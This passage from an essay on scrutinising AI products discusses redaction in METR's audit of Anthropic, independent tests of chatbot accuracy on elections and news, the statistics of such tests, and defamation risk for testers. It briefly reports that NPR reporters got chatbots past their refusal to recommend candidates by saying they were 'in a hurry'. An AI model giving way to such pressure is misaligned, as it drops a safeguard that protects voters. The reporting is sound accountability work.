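In this case, redaction does not seem to have softened the conclusions. METR was free to publish a higher estimate of the acceleration than Anthropic had suggested in August, and to criticise the company's wording. But this was not a very hard test of the agreement, because Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings and some investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards did not work would be a harder test.

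So METR can be independent in reaching its conclusion while readers remain dependent on METR, and on Anthropic's choice of what they may see.

### Better ways to redact

Auditors can reduce the damage redactions do to a finding without publishing the confidential details. At a minimum, they can mark each redaction where it occurs and give its type and reason, such as "training method, removed at the company's request". Readers can then tell whether the redactions cover one technical subject or all the unfavorable findings.

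The auditor should also say how the redactions affect the conclusion. METR disclosed when its findings depended on hidden evidence, which tells readers what they can't check. A stricter standard would require the auditor to say whether a careful reader of the public version would be more or less worried than someone who had read the full version. The auditor can do this without giving any of the redacted details, and the company might still object that it reveals something about them, but it reveals only whether they make the finding more or less worrying.

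Some redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, so a contract could require the company to justify keeping each passage secret after that. Releasing the passages then would be too late to affect decisions about the models in the report, but it would let people check whether the auditor's judgement was sound.

The strongest remedy for redaction is to give the full report to readers who can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies publish a summary or redacted version and share the complete one with their boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The AAIMES Network similarly distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need the details to fix faults. Illinois's new audit law also has a redaction rule.

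When no law requires disclosure, the company decides who can see the redacted parts of a report. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

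Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. His argument is stronger, because White's reasons concern what competitors might learn and she did not explain how a confidential copy would reach them. She could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that MPs could interpret evidence that divided METR's own staff. In that case, Anthropic could show the full report to the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, and let the institute tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

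## How reliable are product tests that the company did not commission?

An MP can find out how well Claude answers questions about elections without a confidential report from Anthropic. Anyone with an account can test the public version, and the company can't redact what they publish. But outsiders have to decide which questions to ask, which version of the product to use, how many times to repeat each question and how to grade the answers. Any of these decisions can change the result by more than the difference between two rival products.

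### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

In 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI products for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The seven were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine, AI Mode and AI Overviews. NPR, the American public radio network, reported the October results the day before the midterm elections.

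According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four products had an average error rate of only about 7%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to most of the products.

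NPR's reporters also ran their own test, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were "in a hurry", and within two or three prompts ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Gemini kept refusing, and none of the chatbots recommended candidates to the independent.

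OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. But a single success is enough to prove that a user can get round the refusal with a few ordinary words. The objection would be strong if the claim were about how often voters receive such lists. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Meta pointed to its spending on safety. SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not respond. Anthropic disputed the way IFPG had tested Claude.

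### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

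The journalists checked the answers for inaccuracies, sourcing problems, opinion presented as fact, added editorial comment and missing context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. For example, three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave the date he died in the same answer.

Reuters asked the companies for comment when the study came out, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 round appears to be the latest.

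### Choosing the questions

The error rate depends largely on how hard the questions are. Excluding problems with sources, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A tester could make the same four assistants look much better or worse by choosing more questions of one kind. The EBU and BBC reduced this risk by picking questions their audiences had searched for, regardless of difficulty.

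IFPG's results show the same effect. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a comparison of news coverage written by a language model, puts the October error rate at 5.1% for all of IFPG's voter questions and 13.9% for voting logistics alone. A headline about "election questions" could use either figure without being wrong.

Some testers choose hard cases on purpose. Before the midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) put 400 prompts to each of six models. It picked ten states for the test, partly because they had recently changed their election rules or had a history of disputes over how they ran elections. A model's information is most likely to be out of date where the rules have just changed, so choosing these states helps find failures, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often an average American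 voter gets a wrong answer.

Tests can also use leading questions, which show whether a chatbot will challenge a false claim but reveal little about how it answers someone who asks neutrally what happened. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on 30 pieces of foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught this falsehood.

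### Choosing the interface

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that IFPG had done part of its research through the developer interface (API), so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal test.

The two versions can differ. Aciman also said that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how it responds to people who ask for voting advice. But that change concerned whom to vote for, and IFPG's error rate concerned matters such as deadlines. It would help to know whether the API version could search the web during the test, because a model without search is much more likely to give last year's date.

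Anthropic is in a better position than IFPG to settle the question. It knows which safeguards operate in each version, and it could ask the website version the same questions and publish the answers. IFPG could publish its internal comparison. Until one of them does, readers can treat the one-in-three figure only as the error rate of Claude as IFPG tested it, since people using the website may have received better answers.

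Tests run through an API will miss more of what users see as companies add features to their apps. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI announced that from the autumn ChatGPT would show American users voting information from Democracy Works, a partner organisation. An API test could miss this feature even if it perfectly recorded what the model wrote.

Using the public app doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. The EBU and BBC tested free versions because most people use those. But testers began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type. Many of the broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on AI assistants reading their websites, so everyday answers may have been worse than the ones the journalists graded.

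### Repeating the questions

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled the first report from its chatbot benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. A tester who asks each question only once cannot tell a lasting fault from a one-off error.

The number of answers also limits how precisely a tester can measure the error rate. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 different questions and gets 14 wrong answers. For an error rate p and n answers, the standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary between similar sets of questions, is:

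√(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error here is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or about 3.5 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 21%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 8.5% to 22%.

The difference between two products' error rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates have sampling error. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and have error rates of 33% and 25%, close to the figures for Claude and Copilot. The standard error of the difference is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 6.4 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −4.5 to 20.5 points. Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show which product is better. With rates of 25% and 10%, close to those of Copilot and ChatGPT, the interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the second product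 does seem to be better.

| Error rates, 100 answers each | Difference | 95% interval for the difference | Can the test tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 25% | 8 points | −4.5 to 20.5 points | No |
| 25% and 10% | 15 points | 5 to 25 points | Yes |

The tester would need about 250 answers from each product to detect a gap between 33% and 25%. Comparing the products question by question can reduce that number if both tend to get the same questions wrong. The example is only illustrative, because Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't give the number of answers per product in IFPG's test. The same arithmetic applies to IFPG's comparison of the API with the website. With 100 answers from each, the two could look "comparable" even if the website's true error rate were several points lower.

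Ranking many products can also show differences that aren't real. Seven products make 21 possible pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear to differ at the 95% level by chance.

Asking a chatbot the same question again adds less information than asking a new one, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If a tester asks 10 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the formula given earlier for auditors who share blind spots shows that the 100 answers provide only as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent ones. The interval around 14% then widens to roughly 4.5% to 36%. Testers therefore need many different questions to estimate an error rate, and repeated runs to find out how stable the answers are.

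Independent tests vary widely in size, which affects how reliably they can compare products. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). A workshop of election officials and AI experts that year rated just 130 answers, 26 from each of five models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged that this was a small sample and rightly treated the differences between three of the models as too small to be meaningful.

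Even a huge sample can miss differences between users. MIT researchers are studying how AI answers about elections change depending on who asks. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about accuracy or bias.

### Grading the answers

The EBU's ranking of the four assistants depends on what counts as a mistake. Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem of some kind, mainly because of its sourcing. It often gave no direct link to a source, which counted as a significant problem even if the answer was correct. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant problems.

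| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately. Gemini did badly on those, and when the EBU and BBC combined the two measures, all four assistants scored between 18% and 22%. The other columns suggest that Gemini's facts were about as reliable as its rivals' but much harder to check, so its figure in the first column does not mean that it was wrong three times out of four.

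Test results that combine several kinds of failure are often confusing. Forum AI, which tests AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots in 2026 and concluded that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Both figures are alarming, but the 90% also includes answers marked down for bias or choice of sources, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots gave false information.

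Refusals are also hard to grade. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, almost double the 18% of a year earlier. But in August 2024 they declined to answer 31% of the time, and a year later they answered every question. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on whether a reader would rather have no answer or a wrong one. When a voter asks about a voting deadline, no answer is usually safer, because the voter will have to look up the date elsewhere.

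An accurate answer can also leave out something the voter needs. *AI and Elections*, from States United, a nonprofit that works on American elections, found that answers without factual errors were still often incomplete.

Finally, graders have to agree on what counts as a serious fault. The EBU and BBC gave their journalists written definitions, examples and video briefings. Project teams then checked every significant problem the journalists reported, but the report describes no similar check on the answers that journalists had passed. Checking only the failures corrects faults reported by mistake without finding the ones journalists missed, so if anything it probably made the assistants look slightly better. A quality review of the kind described earlier would sample both passed and failed answers.

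### Naming the products

For a year, NewsGuard published only the average score of the chatbots in its monthly audits. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explained that every major chatbot repeated false claims, and that singling out a "worst offender" would distract from a problem across the industry. In September 2025, the company published scores for ten named products (NewsGuard, 2025). Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said NewsGuard had kept the results anonymous to encourage the platforms to collaborate, but that the stakes had become too high.

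The scores for individual products show why naming them matters. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its answers, ChatGPT in 40%, Gemini in 17% and Claude in 10%. Users who saw only the 35% average would have trusted Claude far too little and Pi too much. The average also gave the makers of the worst products no public reason to improve.

But the named scores were less precise than they looked. They are consistent with a test of about 30 prompts per chatbot, with three failures for Claude and five for Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's failure rate would then run from about 3.5% to 26%, which easily includes Gemini's rate. Claude's lead over ChatGPT would be harder to attribute to chance.

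NewsGuard said that a year of audits had made its data on individual companies robust enough to publish, yet the scores it published were for August alone. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the average failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. In August it rose to 35%. The false claims in the news change every month, so some of this variation probably reflects how hard the questions were. Publishing each product's average for the whole year would have been fairer than publishing its score for a single month.

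NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It says its data help to fine-tune AI models and provide guardrails for them, so the companies it tests are possible customers. NewsGuard could gain from making chatbots look unreliable, since its data are meant to solve that problem, but it could also gain from going easy on a company that already pays for the data. Its announcement did not identify its AI customers, so readers couldn't check whether any of them had scored well.

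None of this shows that NewsGuard skewed its scores. NewsGuard was right to name the products, because outsiders can then test the same chatbots and more easily detect favoritism toward clients. But it should have stated beside the scores which of the chatbots' makers were its clients.

### Fairness to the company

A company that did not agree to a test should at least have a chance to answer it. A right of reply also protects readers, because the company may know about a broken setting or a faulty question that the testers missed. To reply usefully, the company needs the test dates, as well as the grading rules and sample transcripts discussed earlier. After Forum AI's study, Anthropic asked to review the underlying data, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request was reasonable, because a company cannot rebut a percentage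 without seeing the answers used to calculate it.

Testers should notify the company after they have recorded the answers but before they publish. If they gave notice earlier, the company could adjust the product to suit the test. A week's notice is probably enough for most findings, but if a chatbot is giving voters a false deadline, the testers should tell the company the day they find the error.

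Testers who find a flaw in an AI product have few agreed rules for reporting it. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI with software security, where testers follow rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. A flaw in a model's API may affect every product built on that model, and it isn't clear which companies the tester should warn. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for reporting AI flaws that includes a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw.

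A published result also needs a date and, where possible, a model version. The EBU and BBC listed the model each assistant used during the test and the one it used shortly before publication. By then, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Copilot and Perplexity gave users no choice of model, so outsiders could record little more than the date.

Versions matter even more when testers claim a trend. The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, and the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the second round. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, sampling error alone probably can't explain the drop. But the BBC had moved from paid to free versions of three assistants, and the second set of questions may have been easier because it had fewer fast-moving stories. The comparison therefore doesn't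 show whether the assistants improved.

Publishers should mark corrections clearly, including small ones. NPR, for example, corrected its voting story to say that Tim Chambers, whom it had quoted, worked for Dewey Square Group, not IFPG. If a company shows that a grader was wrong, the testers should correct the number and say how it has changed.

Only a retest can show whether a company's fix worked. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, included one in its study of German state elections in 2024. It told the companies what it had found about two elections held on 1 September, then tested the chatbots again for a third held on 22 September. Microsoft's answers had changed, but the other companies' had not. According to CyberScoop, States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in 2025, but none when it retested both in three states in 2026.

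A retest that finds no errors in 100 answers still leaves some doubt, because the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. The retest should also include new questions, in case the company corrected only the answers to the published ones.

### The only scrutiny many products get

Evaluators who work inside AI companies mostly study catastrophic risks. METR will not check whether Copilot gives the correct registration deadline for Michigan. NPR noted that SpaceX and Microsoft did not publish policies for the midterms. Without IFPG and similar groups, voters would have had little to rely on except the companies' assurances. These groups' tests also lead to changes, as AlgorithmWatch found with Microsoft. Anyone can repeat the tests, so a careless tester risks being caught.

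One argument against relying on these tests is that testers choose topics they expect to go badly, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that fails than one that works. Some testers also compete with the products. The EBU's members are losing readers to AI assistants, and their report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. This doesn't make their grading dishonest. Hiding the assistants' names from the graders kept them from favouring any of the four, but journalists could still have graded all four harshly.

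Most of these tests also don't compare the product with what people would otherwise use. A chatbot with a 10% error rate might be better than a voter's usual source, or much worse than the county election website. When NPR and NewsGuard also put their propaganda questions to four search engines, the chatbots handled them better. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues measured what people learned instead of counting errors in answers, and found that people learned as much from chatbots as from searching the web.

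Results also go out of date quickly, but writers keep using them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (May 2026) cited a test in which ChatGPT's search tool was completely wrong on 57% of 200 queries. The article acknowledged that the numbers were more than a year old but said they "have not improved," based on Forum AI's study. That study used different questions, so it couldn't show whether the old error rate had changed.

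How much these weaknesses should limit what people conclude from a test depends on the decision they are making. A voter who read about IFPG's results in November had good reason to check any deadline from a chatbot against an official website, because checking takes a minute and a wrong deadline could keep them from voting. An election office choosing between Claude and Copilot would have needed to know how many answers each figure was based on, and whether those answers came from the version its staff would use.

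## Can a company sue over a published finding?

A developer whose chatbot does badly in a published test can sue the testers, but no AI developer appears to have sued yet over a finding about an AI product. X Corp. has come closest, by suing nonprofits over research on its social network, which now has the same owner as the chatbot Grok. Testers therefore have to judge their legal risk mostly from older cases about products such as loudspeakers, cars and chocolate. The American testers in those cases paid no damages, but one spent eight years and millions of dollars defending a car review.

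### What a company must prove in America

A company can bring two main kinds of claim over a false finding. For defamation, it must show that the tester was at fault and published a false statement of fact about the company that damaged its reputation. Product disparagement, also called trade libel, concerns the quality of what the company sells, and the company must also prove that it lost money. The Washington Legal Foundation's *court asked to let businesses protect their good name from false reports* (2000) quotes a definition of disparagement as "an intentional disparagement of the quality of property, which results in pecuniary damage". Details vary by state.

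Courts usually treat a famous company, such as OpenAI, as a public figure, which has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the tester knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, regardless of any spite. A tester who dislikes a company but makes an honest mistake has not acted with actual malice. A little-known start-up may count as a private party, which can have an easier defamation case because it may need to prove only that the tester was careless.

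Testers can't be certain that actual malice will always be the standard. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the standard applies to product disparagement. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *actual malice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, that the court turned down a case challenging the standard itself in the summer of 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas used the occasion to criticise the standard again.

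Johnson & Johnson's lawsuits against medical researchers show how much the standard currently protects. A company spun off from Johnson & Johnson sued three researchers who had linked its talc products to cancer. In August 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for the researchers because, Columbia Gorge News reported, the company could prove at most that they had made mistakes. The researchers' checks also helped them. Mealey's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment To Asbestos-Talc Study Authors On Trade Libel Claim* (2026) reports that the evidence showed they had taken steps to exclude people with other, more traditional asbestos exposures.

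A similar suit against another researcher, Jacqueline Moline, shows that an early dismissal may not end the case. Moline had described 33 people with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, whose only known exposure was cosmetic talc. A New Jersey judge dismissed the claims in June 2024, as Tushnet (2024) explained in *lawsuit against plaintiffs' expert witness fails on First Amendment grounds*. But in March 2026 the judge let the company amend its complaint because the company had produced new evidence, according to Mealey's *New Evidence Revives J&J Spinoff's Trade Libel Suit Against Talc Study Author* (2026). An AI tester should expect to defend a dataset years after publishing the result, and should keep the data at least that long.

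### Telling fact from opinion

A company can't win either kind of claim over a pure opinion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out its test for opinion in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011). It considers whether the general tenor of the whole work suggests that the writer was not asserting an objective fact, whether figurative or exaggerated language suggests the same, and whether anyone can prove the statement true or false.

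If a tester calls a chatbot dangerous and gives no reasons, readers may assume that the tester has evidence they haven't seen, and the company can sue over those implied facts even if the tester wrote "in our opinion". If the tester sets out the facts behind the opinion and they are true, readers can judge for themselves whether the facts support it, and American courts protect the opinion.

Suppose the audit body from the earlier example, which tested a chatbot's advice on medicine doses, wants to publish three sentences about a chatbot called Bramble.

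| Sentence | Fact or opinion? | What the tester needs to have kept |
|---|---|---|
| "In our test, pharmacists judged 9% of Bramble's 500 answers about medicine doses unsafe." | Fact | Transcripts, settings, dates and the pharmacists' grades |
| "Bramble is unsafe for children." | Opinion if the report gives the facts behind it; otherwise it may imply facts that readers can't see | The same records, with the reasons for the judgement |
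| "The company hid the flaw." | Fact, about what the company knew and did | Dated evidence that the company knew of the flaw and concealed it |

A court can check the first sentence against the transcripts. A small error, such as printing 9% when the figure was 8.6%, doesn't make a statement false in law. If a grading error had made the figure badly wrong, a well-known company would still have to prove that the audit body knew the figure was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is much easier to prove if the body prints the same figure again after someone has pointed out the error.

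The second sentence is riskier than it looks because some readers will take "unsafe" as a judgement, but others will take it as a claim that Bramble has failed a recognised safety test. The sentence also covers everything a child might do with a chatbot, although the evidence is only about medicine doses. It would be safer to give the error rate for children's medicines and then write, "In our view, parents should not rely on Bramble for these doses."

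The third sentence is the most dangerous because it accuses the company of dishonesty, and testing a chatbot can't show what its makers knew. The company could sue for defamation. The audit body could instead report two dated facts: "We told the company about the fault on 3 March. Its safety page of 20 March did not mention it." Even these facts can mislead if the company was still investigating, so the body should print the company's explanation alongside them.

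### The loudspeaker review

Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, has fought more of these cases than most. In 1970 the magazine said that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room" when played through one Bose loudspeaker system. Consumers Union refused to retract the statement, and Bose sued for product disparagement, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984).

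The engineer who had tested the system testified that the sound had moved back and forth "along the wall" between the speakers. LexPlug's case summary, *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union*, says that his internal report used the phrase "around the room" and that an editor changed it to "about the room". The trial judge decided that the published words were false and that Consumers Union had acted with actual malice.

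The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in 1984. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* explains that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice, rather than defer to the trial judge as they usually do. The Court found that the evidence did not prove malice, because the engineer had described a real effect in the wrong words, which was not enough to show that he knew the description was false.

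The ruling gives testers some room for clumsy wording, but the dispute over a short phrase took 14 years to settle. A tester can avoid most such disputes by having the person who ran the test check the final edited text against the original notes. This is easy with chatbots because the transcript preserves exactly what the product wrote.

### The car that tipped over

Consumers Union came closer to losing a lawsuit over the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle. In April 1988, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), two test drivers took the Samurai 37 times through a course that simulates swerving around an obstacle. It never tipped, and one driver rated it above the three other vehicles tested that day. A former employee later testified that the editor assigned to the article then told one of the drivers, "If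 you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

The organisation's technical director, who was not a test driver, tried next. Two wheels left the ground on his tenth run. Six days later the staff made the turn sharper to reproduce what had happened. The Samurai tipped several times on the new course, and no other vehicle did. The magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" that July and told readers how and why the course had changed.

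Suzuki sued in 1996, after an anniversary issue of the magazine repeated in a caption that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". A trial judge threw out the case in 2000, but a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit revived it. The panel decided that a jury could reasonably believe Consumers Union had rigged the test, given the remarks, the timing of the new course and the way staff had repeated the runs until the car tipped. It did not itself find that the test was rigged. Consumers Union also had debts from a new headquarters and had used the Samurai story to raise money. A financial motive alone can't prove actual malice, but the panel thought it made the claim of rigging more believable.

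The panel also looked at how Consumers Union had responded to the federal road-safety agency, which had called the group's method unscientific and said that a driver could probably make any light utility vehicle roll over. Consumers Union published a detailed reply within months, and the panel found most of it satisfactory. But the reply did not address the criticism that the results depended too much on the driver. The panel thought a jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided the question because it feared the answer.

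Eleven of the circuit's judges wanted to rehear the case. Writing for them, Judge Alex Kozinski argued that researchers are supposed to redesign a test when they find a new danger, and that the magazine had disclosed everything readers needed to judge the result. He noted that the road-safety agency had later considered using the Consumers Union manoeuvre. He also cited a report that by September 1999 Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and another carmaker, Isuzu.

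The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Supreme Court denies review Suzuki v. Consumers Union*, and the two sides settled in 2004. Consumers Union said in a statement attached to its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2013) that it retracted nothing and paid Suzuki nothing. Each side claimed a limited victory, the Reporters Committee reported in *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*. In the same article, a lawyer whose group had backed Suzuki said that companies in such cases often care more about a public statement clearing their name than about money.

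Kozinski's argument is convincing for the original article, but less so for the anniversary caption, which left out the explanation that made the article fair. Susan Graber, a third judge on the panel, made a similar distinction and would have let a jury consider only two of the dozens of disputed statements. One was the caption, because a jury could find that the car had to be "coaxed" into tipping. The other was a later claim that Consumers Union had designed the new course because it had already discovered the car's tendency to roll over.

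People who test chatbots often work much as the Samurai's testers did. When a question gets a harmless answer, they reword it until the chatbot fails. This is a legitimate way to find flaws, but the report should say how many attempts it took. The test plan should also set out when the team may change its questions and when it will stop. If the team changes them, it should put the new questions to every product. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer only on the fortieth attempt, the report can say that it "can be made to" give one, but not that it "easily" does.

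A company's lawyers may read a team's joking messages aloud in court. The judges in the Suzuki case weighed remarks such as "That looked pretty good", which a videotape had recorded after the car tipped. A cheerful message doesn't make a result false, and a rule against celebrating failures would be hard to enforce. Complete records of every run, including those in which the product did well, are a better defence.

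Repeating old findings also carries a legal risk. Consumers Union referred to the Samurai rating at least 24 times between 1988 and 1996. If an AI tester keeps quoting an error rate after the company has replaced the model, the company has a much better argument against the tester than it had over the original report. Each repetition should include the test date and a link to the method.

### The ranking without a product test

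Gartner, a research firm, ranks technology companies on a chart called the Magic Quadrant. It classed ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, as a "Niche Player". ZL sued for defamation and trade libel, claiming $132 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit 'misleading'* reported ZL's complaint that businesses "expect better from Gartner than mere opinions-not-based-on-fact".

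Gartner won without a trial. The Ninth Circuit pointed to the disclaimer at the start of each report, which called the contents opinions that might change without notice. Gartner's method also fit that description. It scored companies on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", using 15 categories, only one of which directly concerned the product. It relied on conversations with customers and references from vendors, and the court saw no sign that it had tested anything.

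The same disclaimer would give the dosage finding very little protection, because a court can check "9% of 500 answers" even if the tester calls it an opinion. A scope limitation helps more because it narrows the claim to what the tester can prove.

Gartner was safer because it hadn't tested the software, whereas a body that runs careful tests publishes numbers that a company can attack. The decision does not bind later courts, but in 2020 Gartner also beat NetScout, another company unhappy with its ranking, in Connecticut's highest court. Penn's *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*, a summary on the court system's website, notes that Gartner also sells consulting to some of the vendors it rates. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity" of its research. That overstates the ruling, because the court protected the ranking as opinion, and the law can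 fully protect an opinion that is neither independent nor correct.

### England and Germany

A tester faces different risks in England, where the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement is true. The Defamation Act 2013 partly offsets this by requiring a business that sues to show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lachaux v Independent Print* that a claimant must show a statement's real effect, not just how damaging the words are. A developer would need evidence such as cancelled contracts, which could be hard to find if its sales were growing.

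The act's public-interest defence also protects a tester who got something wrong, provided the statement concerned a matter of public interest and the tester reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The judge considers all the circumstances and makes allowance for editorial judgement. Quality review and a fair chance for the company to reply would help show that the belief was reasonable. A separate defence covers honest opinion, but the tester must indicate what the opinion is based on.

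Another section protects statements in scientific and academic journals if the editor and at least one independent expert have reviewed them, unless the author acted with malice. Review by an audit body's own committee doesn't qualify, however rigorous it is. The body could publish in a journal instead, if it can accept the delay.

German courts look more directly at how the tester worked. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that a product test is lawful if it is neutral, expert and objective. A test counts as objective if the testers made a genuine effort to get the right result, even if the result is wrong. The court gave testers wide freedom to choose their methods, as long as the methods and conclusions are defensible. This standard suits AI testing well, since experts disagree about the best way to measure a chatbot but can usually recognise an indefensible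 method.

The freedom to publish findings has limits. In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known product tester, gave Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate its lowest grade. The label promised natural flavouring, but Stiftung Warentest said the manufacturer had used chemically produced piperonal, which tastes a little like vanilla. Ritter Sport obtained an injunction from a Munich court, and an appeal court upheld it in September 2014.

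The laboratory found piperonal in the chocolate, but its tests did not show how the piperonal was made. Stiftung Warentest inferred that, and readers would have taken the inference for a test result. AI testers are tempted to do the same. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave last year's voting deadline, but not whether the cause was old training data or a failed web search. Testers can still offer an explanation if they say clearly that they inferred it.

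### The EU's anti-SLAPP directive

The cost of defending a lawsuit may be enough to silence a small critic, even if the company wouldn't win. Lawsuits brought for this purpose are called SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation. Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws that let a court dismiss such cases early. California's law also makes a company that loses at this stage pay the critic's legal fees.

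In 2024 the EU adopted its own rules against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), in Directive 2024/1069. They cover people and organisations that speak out on matters of public interest, which should include those that test widely used AI products. A court can dismiss a claim early if it is manifestly unfounded, and the company has to show that it isn't. The court can also make the company provide security for the defendant's costs and impose penalties if the case is abusive. If a company wins a SLAPP outside the EU against somebody based in the EU, courts in the EU must refuse to enforce the judgment, and the defendant can claim compensation at home.

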